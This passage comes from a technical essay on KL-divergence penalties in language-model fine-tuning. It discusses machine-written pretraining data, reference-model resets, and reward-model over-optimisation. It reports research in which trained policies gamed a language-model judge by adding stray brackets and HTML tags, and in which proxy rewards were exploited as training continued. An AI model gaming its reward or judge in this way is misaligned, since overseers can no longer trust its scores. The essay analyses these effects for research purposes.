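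They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on half original and half rephrased web text, then tested them on 12 benchmarks. The best ordinary web corpus gave an average score of 13.8 out of 100. Rephrasing pages as mathematical word problems raised this to 15.3, and rephrasing them as tables raised it to 14.8. A generator with one billion parameters did at least as well as one with 27 billion, so rephrasing doesn't need a large model.

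The information in a rephrased page may come from a person, but the wording and format come from the model that rephrased it. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning don't penalise this and can favour a corpus that is less like human writing, as the success of word problems and tables suggests.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are trained on rephrased pages and on examples of the kind developers normally keep for supervised fine-tuning, such as questions with worked answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divides its web data into five groups, two of them synthetic, and lists separate synthetic sets of fine-tuning-style examples for code, science and general topics. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a collection of synthetic pretraining data on code concepts, formal logic, economics and multiple-choice questions. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web pages together supply about 49%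 of the tokens in the first three quarters of pretraining and 38% in the last quarter. These percentages don't measure the machine-written share, because they include pages written by people and exclude the corpus's synthetic fine-tuning-style examples.

A model's corpus can include the output of other companies' models. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports training on an NVIDIA collection for which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had generated many of the questions and solutions. The habits of the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models could therefore pass through NVIDIA's dataset into EngGPT2. Alibaba was already using its own models' output in 2024. Its technical report on Qwen2 from that year says that earlier Qwen models synthesised pretraining data and that the corpus included instruction data covering many tasks.

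Some of this material enters during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) describe this stage as mixing specialised text, often including instructions with responses, into general pretraining data. They trained models with up to a billion parameters and found that mid-training helped most when its data resembled the later fine-tuning data more closely than ordinary web text did. For example, adding code reduced the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.17 to 1.89. A mixture with 5% instruction data made almost no difference, so including text in the instruction format doesn't guarantee a large effect.

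Developers generally choose mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. If they then use the mid-trained model as the reference, the KL penalty doesn't measure any of the change from mid-training.

Microsoft, by contrast, used no text from language models in MAI-Thinking-1's 30 trillion tokens of pretraining or 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training. It also excluded open training datasets, scored web pages with an AI-text detector, and removed sites where it found extensive AI content. In some pipelines, a language model chose which passages to keep but could not write new ones.

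This removes the text that developers add on purpose and reduces AI text from the web, but some probably remains. Microsoft's web data runs to September 2025 and its code to June 2025, when many programmers already worked with AI assistants. A filter for automatically generated files won't catch a change that a programmer made with an assistant's help and submitted under their own name.

Singh (2026), head of pretraining at the company Arcee AI, compares these recipes with older ones in the talk *The Base Model is Dead*. Web text, including Wikipedia, made up about 85% of GPT-3's training mixture in 2020, while general web text makes up 15% of MAI-Thinking-1's. Singh argues that base models were once general models of human knowledge and now serve as preparation for reasoning and agentic work. He points out that some developers now train on reasoning traces, which are long records of a model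 working through a problem and resemble little that people write.

### Whose writing the filters keep

Even a corpus with no machine text would represent some people much more than others. For its general web text, Microsoft AI used a model to rate pages on properties such as educational value, accuracy and writing quality, and discarded the lowest-scoring 70% of English pages. After further filters, about 4.6 billion of the 73.4 billion distinct English pages in its own crawl remained, or roughly 6%. This filtering is much more likely to keep one person's careful explanation of photosynthesis than another's angry product review.

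Language models often help choose which text to keep. Microsoft used one to judge the quality of web pages about code, with a prompt tuned on about 2,000 human labels. According to Niklaus and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's scores came from an assistant version of Llama. Even if people wrote every sentence in a collection filtered this way, the model's judgements still affect how common each kind of sentence is.

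Developers repeat some sources and use little of others. Microsoft trained on its mathematical text 5.3 times on average, but used only 6% of its general multilingual text. On average, a page of mathematics therefore had nearly 90 times as much weight as a page of general multilingual text.

Selection affects the human reading of the KL penalty less severely than machine text does. Suppose that people wrote all the pages before filtering, and let h be the distribution of those pages. If a filter keeps 6.3% of them, no page can become more than 1/0.063, or about 16, times as common after filtering. A perfect predictor of the filtered collection then satisfies the earlier condition b ≤ M · h with M = 16, so a policy's divergence from h is at most 2.8 nats greater than its measured divergence from b. Repeating sources makes M larger but still finite, whereas machine text that people would never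 write makes it infinite.

The human text also changes over time and with the method of collection. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of sites in their collections doubled or tripled in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage. They also trained a small model on each year's text and found that each model predicted text from nearby years better than text from distant ones. A model trained on many years of text learns an average of writers from different periods, in proportions that depend partly on the crawler.

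### What a machine-written share does to a divergence budget

The share of machine text sets an upper limit on how much KL divergence a policy needs to write only machine text. Suppose that a fraction ε of the documents comes from a machine source m and the rest comes from people. A perfect predictor of the corpus is then

b = (1 − ε) · h + ε · m.

The first term is never negative, so no document is more than 1/ε times as likely under m as under b, and

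D(m||b) ≤ ln(1/ε).

If 24% of documents come from the machine source, a policy can write entirely like that source with at most 1.43 nats of divergence per document. As with the silent teacher, most of the divergence comes early, so this limit doesn't grow with the document's length.

The divergence from human writing has no such limit. If the machine source diverges from human writing by 0.1 nats per token, a thousand-token document in its style diverges by 100 nats from human writing but by at most 1.43 nats from the base model.

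A policy that writes wholly like people diverges from the base model by at most ln(1/0.76), or 0.27 nats. If the two sources never produce the same document, a policy that writes wholly like the machine diverges by only 1.15 nats more. The optimal penalised policy would write like the machine half the time if doing so earned an extra reward of 1.15β per document, and more often if the extra reward were larger.

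A real model's errors in predicting each source add to these limits. For Chinchilla, the earlier estimate of this error was 157 nats per thousand tokens of corpus text. If machine text is more regular and a network learns it more accurately, these errors could widen the difference, so that a real base model favours the machine source by more than the mixture alone implies.

The 24% figure is for web pages in one month, so it shouldn't be used as the value of ε for any particular model. Pages differ in length, and a corpus usually combines many years of crawls, including years with almost no AI text. Web text may also be a small part of the corpus. If 24% of MAI-Thinking-1's general web text were AI text, that text would make up less than 4% of the model's pretraining tokens. But when developers add synthetic data, their corpus may contain a much larger share of machine-written text than the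 web does.

| Situation | Effective machine share | Most nats needed to write like the machine source |
|---|---|---|
| 24% of documents are machine-written | 24% | 1.4 |
| A filter then removes nine tenths of them and no human documents | 3.1% | 3.5 |
| The policy copies one system that wrote a tenth of the machine documents | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| The prompt is 50 times as common in machine documents as in human ones | 94% | 0.06 |
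| The prompt is 50 times as common in human documents | 0.6% | 5.1 |

Filtering has limited benefits because the bound depends on a logarithm. A detector that removes 90% of AI documents raises the bound by only about 2 nats.

The prompt can matter more than the filter, because an opening that usually precedes machine-written text makes the model more likely to produce machine-like text throughout its continuation. Reinforcement learning for assistants mostly uses prompts addressed to an assistant. Kang and colleagues instead asked base models to continue as the human user, which may help explain why they found the models so close to human dialogue.

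AI-edited pages complicate the split between h and m. Visokay and colleagues count a page as AI text if a language model revised it, and Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of texts that people had written with models. A page on which a chatbot corrected the grammar may be very close to what its author would have written alone. In that case, treating all AI-edited pages as a separate source overstates the difference between the machine source and people.

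The answer also depends on how we define h. People choose to publish most AI text, and many read and approve it first, so this text belongs to h if h describes what people post online in 2026. It is contamination only if h describes the words people would compose themselves. The second definition is closer to what most people would mean by human behaviour, but the corpus rarely records which pages people wrote themselves.

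### Base models that refuse requests

If base models have absorbed assistants' writing, they might behave like assistants before anyone trains them to. Refusals are the clearest example. In tests on several open models, base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat-trained versions refused 90% and 3%. For two of the models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the experimenters found a direction in the chat model's activations that controls refusal. Adding this direction to the base model's activations made it refuse, and removing it made it comply, so chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

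Copies of chatbot conversations on the web can explain at most part of why base models refuse requests, because the first LLaMA model also refused some, and its training data came from before ChatGPT's release. People refuse requests too, and a base model could learn from help desks, forums or fiction that an assistant turns down dangerous ones. The prompt also matters. One base model refused every harmful request when the prompt's introduction described a chat between a curious user and a helpful AI assistant, though many of its refusals were clumsy.

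Deliberate choices about the corpus could also explain the refusals. Qwen2's developers added instruction data, and Qwen 1.5's may have done the same. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce harmful content, which would also remove examples of people answering harmful requests. These causes can act together, and refusal rates alone don't show how much each contributes. A better test would be to train two base models on corpora that differ only in whether they contain AI text.

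Whatever the cause, this behaviour affects what the KL penalty measures. Suppose the 48% applied to every harmful request. Raising the refusal rate to 90% would then require only 0.4 nats of divergence from the base model. If the people in h refused such requests 1% of the time, the same 90% rate would require at least 3.8 nats of divergence from h. Most developers would welcome this change, but the penalty would be just as small for an unwanted habit that the base model had picked up in the same way.

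### Can the machine share feed on itself?

Each generation of models produces text that may end up in the next generation's training corpus. If new models are trained only on the output of earlier ones, rare kinds of text can disappear permanently. Researchers call this model collapse. A common reply is that developers can keep the old human text in the corpus.

In a simple model of repeated training, variety falls far more when model-written text replaces the corpus than when it is added to it. Variety here is the chance that two randomly chosen documents are of different kinds, and each new language model learns the proportions in its corpus exactly. If every generation replaces the corpus with n documents sampled from the latest language model, random sampling multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/n each time. With n = 1,000, an expected 37% of the original variety remains after a thousand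 generations. If each generation instead adds its n documents to all the earlier ones, the kth addition reduces expected variety by a fraction 1/(n(k + 1)²). The expected total loss then never exceeds 0.65/n of the original variety, which is less than 0.1% for the same n.

Experience so far is consistent with this. Singh acknowledges the worry that careless use of synthetic data can ruin a model, but reports good results from using large amounts of rephrased text in Arcee's own Trinity Large. Rephrasing also ties each synthetic document to an original, so training on rephrased text differs from training only on text that another model made up.

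However, the calculation covers only random sampling errors. If every generation of models also shares a habit that people lack, keeping the human documents dilutes the habit but doesn't remove it. After nine equal additions, human documents are a tenth of the corpus. By the mixture bound, a policy could then write entirely like the models with at most 0.11 nats of divergence, while writing entirely like people could take up to 2.3 nats.

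## What is the reference after several rounds of fine-tuning?

Besta and colleagues describe the usual reference as a snapshot of the policy after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. Some developers replace this snapshot with the current policy during training, sometimes several times. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero without moving the policy any closer to human behaviour.

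### From the base model to a supervised model

If the reference is a supervised model s, the policy's divergence from people has three parts:

D(π||h) = D(π||s) + E_π[log(s/b)] + E_π[log(b/h)].

The penalty limits only D(π||s). The last term is the base model's log-ratio gap. The middle term measures how much more likely supervised fine-tuning made the outputs that the policy produces, and it can be large before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose the base model answers questions in the style of an assistant once in a thousand tries, and fine-tuning makes it do so every time. The supervised model is then at least 6.9 nats from the base model, but D(π||s) is zero for a policy that copies the supervised model.

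Fine-tuning can bring the reference closer to h if h describes the people who wrote the example answers. InstructGPT's reference, for example, was trained to imitate OpenAI's contractors and may well predict their answers better than the base model does.

In other pipelines, a model wrote the fine-tuning examples. In *Scaling Up RL*, a technical report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning, so NVIDIA's first reference already imitated a model shaped by rewards, and the KL penalty did not count that earlier change.

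A model trained directly on people's answers can still be easy to tell apart from those people. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on a dataset of Reddit posts with human summaries. A larger reward model, standing in for human judgement, then compared the models' summaries with the human ones. A perfect imitator would win half the comparisons, but the fine-tuned models won only 16% to 28%. Their average total variation distance from the human writers must therefore have been at least 0.22 for the best model and 0.34 for the worst. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and bigger models would probably imitate better.

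The reference is often a distilled model, which is a small model trained to imitate a larger one. Cha and Cho argue that distillation keeps common behaviour and drops rare behaviour. They illustrate this with a distribution that has eight peaks, a model that covers six of them, and a distilled version that covers four. Samples from the two models were equally plausible, with an average log-probability of −2.27 under the true distribution. But the distilled model gave true data an average log-probability of −2.96, compared with −2.01 for the original model, so its forward divergence from the true distribution was almost a nat higher.

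If the reference is a distilled model that has lost a behaviour people show, the policy will have trouble recovering it. The policy rarely produces the behaviour, so it is rarely rewarded for it, and when it does produce it, the KL penalty is large. Cha and Cho found the same pattern in a family of small language models, where training on preferences before distillation gave higher rewards than training after it. A supervised reference can therefore make a policy less like people by keeping it too close to the supervised model, as well as by understating how far it has moved.

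### What happens at a reset

In the original use of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the reference was typically the previous version of the policy. Cha and Cho point out that developers of language models almost always use the initial supervised model instead. A reference reset partly restores the older practice. Developers train with the usual penalty for a while, copy the policy's current weights into the reference, and continue training with the same formula. Right after the copy, the two models are identical, so the measured divergence is zero.

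An NVIDIA team introduced the method under this name in an earlier 2025 paper, *ProRL*. *Scaling Up RL* gives a detailed schedule for a model trained on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions. When scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving, the team made what it called a hard reset, which replaced the reference and cleared the optimiser's state (its running record of past gradients).

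| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started without the instruction data | Validation scores rose, then fell |
| 2 | Reset the reference | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Added the instruction data | The model began repeating answers and failing to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised answers that didn't end properly | Answers got somewhat shorter, then gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Doubled the samples per prompt and made two resets | Scores rose, as did answer length |
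| 8 | Doubled the context length | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

When the team extended run 1 without a reset, scores on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. Scores recovered after a reset, but the team changed the reference and cleared the optimiser at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Several later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples.

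The team says it uses resets because the KL term can grow until it dominates the training objective and the policy hardly changes. The KL coefficient β was only 0.0001, so it took ten thousand nats to offset one unit of the normalised reward. A penalty this weak barely limits where a fully trained policy could end up, but it did affect the path of training, including how varied the policy's outputs remained.

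A reset also makes whatever the policy has learned so far part of the new reference. Run 3 ended with a model that repeated itself. If the team had copied that model into the reference, the penalty would have made the habit harder to remove, just as it normally makes such a habit harder to learn.

In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) used resets to train models that describe images. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model but has the same KL-penalised optimum. They trained on 5,000 easy pairs, then 9,000 medium ones, then 7,000 hard ones. They reset the reference to the latest policy after each of the first two stages to stop a distant reference from constraining the later stages too tightly. *A Theory of Policy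 Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on resets discussed below, also cites DeepSeek's work as an example of the practice.

### Where repeated rounds lead

By the formula for the optimal policy, a first round that starts from π₀ and runs until it converges gives

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". After a reset, π₁ is the reference, so the second round gives

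π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β).

After N rounds,

π_N ∝ π₀ · exp(N·r/β),

which is also the optimum of a single round with the penalty weight β/N. Ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both derive this result. If the reward changes between rounds, as it did across Li and colleagues' three stages, the exponent contains the sum of the rewards instead of N times one of them.

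Outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under π₀, but rewards can change probabilities by more with every round. With rewards between 0 and 1, one round can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(1/β), and N rounds by at most exp(N/β). At β = 0.5, this limit rises from about 7.4 after one round to about 22,000 after five.

The measured divergences give little sign of this growth, as a normal distribution shows. Let π₀ have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let the reward be the value drawn, and let β = 1. Each converged round then raises the mean by 1 and leaves the spread unchanged. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means. Each round therefore has a measured divergence of 0.5 nats, and ten rounds have a total of 5. But the final mean is 10, so the policy's divergence from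 its starting point is

D(π₁₀||π₀) = 10²/2 = 50 nats.

Even if the starting model matched people perfectly (π₀ = h), the policy would end up 50 nats from people after ten rounds. The penalty in the tenth round would be only 0.5 nats, because it is measured from a reference that is already nine standard deviations from the starting model. The policy would produce a value above 10 half the time, whereas a person would do so about once in 10²³ tries.

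Adding up the divergences from all the rounds doesn't solve the problem either, because the total depends on how often the developers reset the reference, even when the final policy is the same. With no resets, moving the mean from 0 to 10 gives a measured divergence of 50 nats. Making the same move in ten rounds gives a total of 5 nats, and making it in a hundred rounds at β = 10, each moving the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, gives 0.5.

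The final divergence also depends on the directions of the shifts. If each of the ten rounds moved the policy by one standard deviation in a direction at right angles to all the others, the divergence would be 5 nats. If later rounds undid earlier ones, it could be zero. The shifts accumulate most consistently when every round uses the same reward.

For a repeated reward, the shortfall has an exact formula. Write J_k for the average reward after round k. Then

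D(π_N||π₀) = Σ D(π_k||π_{k−1}) + (1/β) · Σ (J_N − J_k),

with both sums running from k = 1 to N. The first sum is the total measured divergence. The second is never negative, because the average reward doesn't fall from one converged round to the next. In the normal example the average reward after round k is k, so the missing amount is 9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0 = 45 nats.

The formula holds because each round's measured divergence averages log(π_k/π_{k−1}) over the outputs of π_k. The final divergence averages the same quantity over the final policy's outputs, which score higher and so have larger log-ratios. The more reward the policy gains after a given round, the more that round's measured divergence understates the round's contribution to the final divergence.

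### The odd reply with resets

Resetting the reference also lets a base model's error grow under a penalty strong enough to contain it with a fixed reference. Suppose the odd reply, which people give once in a billion times and the base model once in ten thousand, earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β = 0.5. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy gives the reply 0.07% of the time, however long training continues. With a reset after each converged round, the reply becomes more frequent every round.

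| Round | Probability of the odd reply | Nats from current reference | Nats from base model | Nats from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.5 | 5.7 | 13.6 |

No round has a measured divergence above half a nat, and the five measurements add up to less than 0.8 nats. A limit of 1 nat from the base model would have stopped the policy during round 4, but the same limit from the current reference would never have taken effect.

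These results assume that each round runs until the policy reaches its optimum. Real rounds stop earlier, so N resets usually move a policy less than the formula implies. The formula still gives the direction of the change, but how far the policy actually moves has to be measured.

### Why developers reset anyway

Huang and colleagues give a reason to prefer many rounds with a strong penalty to one round with a weak penalty. A policy learns from good answers only if it sometimes produces them. The researchers construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six tries on average to produce a best answer. But ordinary gradient training with a fixed reference can make the best answers extremely rare before they become common, even while the average reward rises. The number of training steps needed then grows exponentially as the target gets closer to the maximum.

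A penalty measured from the base model doesn't prevent this. It has to be weak for the policy to get near the maximum reward, and in the constructed problem a weak penalty has little effect until the best answers have almost disappeared. If the reference is reset each round, the penalty can be strong in every round. Then, if training solves each round accurately enough, the policy's probability of producing a best answer stays at least half the base model's for most prompts.

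The average reward also approaches its maximum. After T rounds, the shortfall is at most β · ln(2C)/T, where C is the average number of tries the base model needs to produce a best answer. With C = 6 and β = 1, the shortfall drops to 0.01 or less within about 250 rounds. The proof that practical algorithms can solve each round accurately enough applies to a simplified model, in which training adjusts weights on fixed features and the reward is a linear function of those features.

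Developers who trust the reward will want this result. For those who added the penalty because they don't trust the reward, the result means that a strong penalty no longer stops the policy from maximising that reward. In the theory, success means scoring well on the given reward, whether or not it matches what people want.

Ackermann and colleagues tested that difference directly. For summarisation, they treated a large reward model's preferences as the true ones and trained smaller reward models on them. They then trained policies to maximise a small model's scores and used the large model to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. In runs with resets, they replaced the reference every 200 steps, except when testing other intervals. In a separate task on following general instructions, they used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to supply the preferences and evaluate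 the results.

| Task and model | Supervised model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
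| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

The percentages are win rates against the reference answers in each dataset. Resets clearly helped three of the four summarisation models, but on instructions they helped only the smallest model, by half a percentage point. The researchers repeated the whole pipeline twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and resets beat the fixed reference in one of the two repeats. The evidence for resets is therefore strong for summarisation and weak for instructions.

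A weaker penalty does not fully explain the summarisation result. The researchers searched over β separately for each method. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. No value tried with a fixed reference matched the resets. They also tried keeping the original reference but lowering the weight to β/i in round i, which has the same optimum as resetting after every converged round. This schedule beat a constant β but still did worse than resets.

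So two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can produce different policies. In another comparison, policies trained with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 and with resets at β = 0.3 reached similar scores on the small reward model after 1,200 steps, but the policy trained with resets scored much higher on the large one. Ackermann and colleagues think each reset keeps the policy near a region where the small reward model is accurate, which a falling β doesn't do. They connect this with the size of the training gradients.

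This evidence counts against the view that a moving reference must lead to more exploitation of the reward, but it doesn't show that the policy stays closer to people. A policy that wrote exactly like the human summarisers would win half of its comparisons with them, so a 78% win rate means that training has moved the policy away from human writing and towards something the judge prefers. That is good for a summariser, but the penalty now has little to do with how closely the policy resembles the people who wrote the summaries.

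Resetting the reference can also fail to help when there is no separate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues compared direct preference optimisation with and without resets. The version with resets did slightly worse on both Pythia models and slightly better on both Qwen models.

### Keeping an anchor alongside a moving reference

A moving reference can make training more stable, but only a fixed one can limit the total distance from the starting point. Developers can use both, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do for image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. Methods in their area often update the reference towards the current model because a fixed one becomes a poor guide as training progresses. They warn that if the reference follows the model too closely, drift can build up over many updates, and the model may exploit errors in the reward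 more.

They therefore keep a moving reference and add a KL penalty for diverging from the original pretrained model. The strength of this penalty depends on the reward, to allow fast learning early on and limit exploitation later. They report less exploitation on measures of image quality that weren't used in training, though the method includes several other changes.

An idealised version with constant weights shows why the extra penalty matters. Let a be the penalty weight for the moving reference and c the weight for the fixed one. A converged round then gives

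π_{k+1} ∝ (π_k^a · π₀^c · exp(r))^{1/(a+c)}.

If the rounds continue, the policy approaches

π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/c).

The weight a affects only how quickly the policy approaches its limit. The limit itself depends on c, and is the policy that one round of training with a fixed reference and β = c would produce. In the normal example with a = 1 and c = 0.5, the mean rises by two thirds in the first round and by less in each later one, and never passes 2. The divergence from the start never exceeds 2 nats. Without the fixed reference, it would reach 50 nats after ten rounds and continue to grow.

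When c is zero, enough rounds of fine-tuning can move the model any finite distance from the original. Developers who describe the penalty as an anchor to the original model therefore need to keep that model in the objective, or at least stop training when the divergence from it reaches a set limit.

### Which divergence developers report

A published KL figure means little unless the developers say which checkpoint they measured it from. Ackermann and colleagues plot scores against the divergence from the initial supervised model, so their figures include all the change across resets but not the change that supervised fine-tuning made to the pretrained model.

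The NVIDIA team monitored the divergence from the current reference, which works for detecting unstable training. A sudden rise was one of the signs that led the team to reset the reference. But each reset restarts the measurement, and *Scaling Up RL* doesn't report the total divergence from DeepSeek's distilled model or from the Qwen model it was built on. A reader who saw only the last run's figure could think the policy had barely changed, even after eight runs.

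Developers can measure the missing total, which is the final policy's divergence from a chosen starting model, unlike its divergence from people. They can estimate the total in the usual way from the final policy's outputs, without the intermediate references. If the starting model is the base model, the estimate also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, whether people or other models wrote the examples.

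The measurement takes little compute compared with training. Besta and colleagues note that running the reference over every sampled output can take a lot of compute at scale, but a check at the end needs only a sample of outputs. In the normal example, the log-ratios average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so averaging over a hundred outputs would give the total to within about 1 nat. Language-model outputs may vary more and need a larger sample.

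Measuring the total divergence from the starting model requires access to that model, which must be able to score the same text. NVIDIA released its final model, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models are also public, so outsiders could measure the total in that case. For a proprietary model, usually only the developer has the earlier checkpoints.

The prompts also determine which changes the measurement can detect. A policy may have changed greatly on programming problems but very little in conversation.

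## Does the penalty need a human reference to do its job?

The KL penalty needs a reference model that behaves like people only if developers want the penalty to make the policy as safe as a group of people they trust. It does not need one to keep the proxy reward accurate or to preserve the model's fluency and skills.

### Keeping the proxy reward accurate

A reward model learns from comparisons between particular answers, and its scores become less reliable for answers unlike those. The penalty helps if the reference produces the kind of answers that the reward model learned from, whether people or a model wrote them.

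Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before a reward model's scores become misleading. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true or "gold" reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of outputs generated by a policy. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

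The gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the curves that fitted best were

gold reward = d · (u − w · log d) for reinforcement learning,

gold reward = d · (u − w · d) for best-of-n sampling,

where u and w are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. By the first formula, the whole gain has disappeared once the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. By the second, it has disappeared at four times that value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

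People shaped this experiment through the example answers used to fine-tune the starting policy and the preferences used to train the large reward model. But the smaller reward models learned only from answers written by a model, so their scores could have been less accurate for a policy that wrote exactly like people than for one that stayed near its starting point. Even a perfect model of people could therefore be a worse reference for keeping the scores accurate than the model that wrote those answers.

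In these experiments, raising the penalty's weight let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO, the algorithm they used, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which may have reduced the effect of an explicit penalty.

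How large a divergence the reward model can support depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

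σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7 nats, and ten times as many support about 11. Any divergence beyond that can't raise the limit on the gain, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The proof holds for any reference that generates answers without access to their rewards. In the experiments, an assistant version of Qwen3 was the reference and also generated all the compared answers, which a large reward model evaluated. The predicted relation fitted the results with R² between 97% and 99%. The proxy reward can evidently support a predictable amount of optimisation even when no person wrote any of the answers.

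### Replacing the penalty with a limit on the gradient

Developers can also keep the proxy reward accurate without measuring distance from any model. Besides testing reference resets, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with gradient regularisation. Training moves the policy's parameters along the gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The gradient's length is the rate of that increase. Their method subtracts a multiple of the squared length from the objective, which steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward.

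The argument for flat regions assumes that nearly identical answers have nearly the same true quality. If so, when the proxy score jumps between two such answers, at least one of the scores is wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy reward is therefore more likely to be exploiting an error. The code finds the direction that reduces the gradient's length by taking a tiny step along the gradient, computing the gradient again and comparing the two.

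The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They graded the answers with either a fixed rule or a small language model that was given the correct answer.

| Model and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, fixed rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, fixed rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
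| 0.5B, model as judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The percentages are true accuracy on test problems. With a fixed rule, the KL penalty made no difference or did harm. With a judge that the policy could fool, training without restraint almost destroyed the larger model's accuracy. The policies learned to add stray brackets and HTML tags that raised the judge's scores. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this, but gradient regularisation did better.

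Gradient regularisation also did better than the KL penalty on general instructions, where a trained reward model supplied the reward. The largest policy beat the dataset's reference answers 44.2% of the time with neither method, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. All these runs used early stopping, so the KL penalty gave a benefit beyond that of early stopping, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

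The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the proof concerns continuous actions, not text. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a proxy reward could be wrong over a wide, flat region, and that their method might then encourage exploitation. The method also doesn't limit how far the policy moves from its starting point or from human behaviour.

### Training without a penalty

Several developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL term. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says that its reinforcement learning for reasoning omits the KL term from GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Programs can check most of the answers at that stage. The formula for training on web search and software tasks has no KL term either. The report doesn't say whether there was a penalty in the general stage,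 where a reward model fitted to human preferences supplies part of the score.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, goes further, because a language model judged some of the answers. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts used to train its reasoning model were general chat. The developers removed the KL term to allow larger changes to the policy, and report that this led to neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. However, they removed it only from the last stage of training. The preceding stage used direct preference optimisation, which has a KL penalty built into its objective.

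A reference for that last stage wouldn't have represented human behaviour very closely anyway. Olmo 3's supervised training used reasoning traces from other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and both the preferred and rejected answers in its preference data came from Qwen models.

Other results are mixed. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which a penalty of 0.001 per nat pulled the policy back until its divergence was near zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, adds that scores on a mathematics competition then levelled off. The survey also lists four other projects that did well without the penalty and two that did well with it.

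In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, GRPO collapsed without the KL term when rewards were rare and came only at the end of an episode. The penalty measured the policy's divergence from the snapshot that had generated the current batch of data. It was meant to stop the policy from drifting away from that data between updates, so the reference had to be recent but didn't have to be human.

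### Preserving fluency and skills

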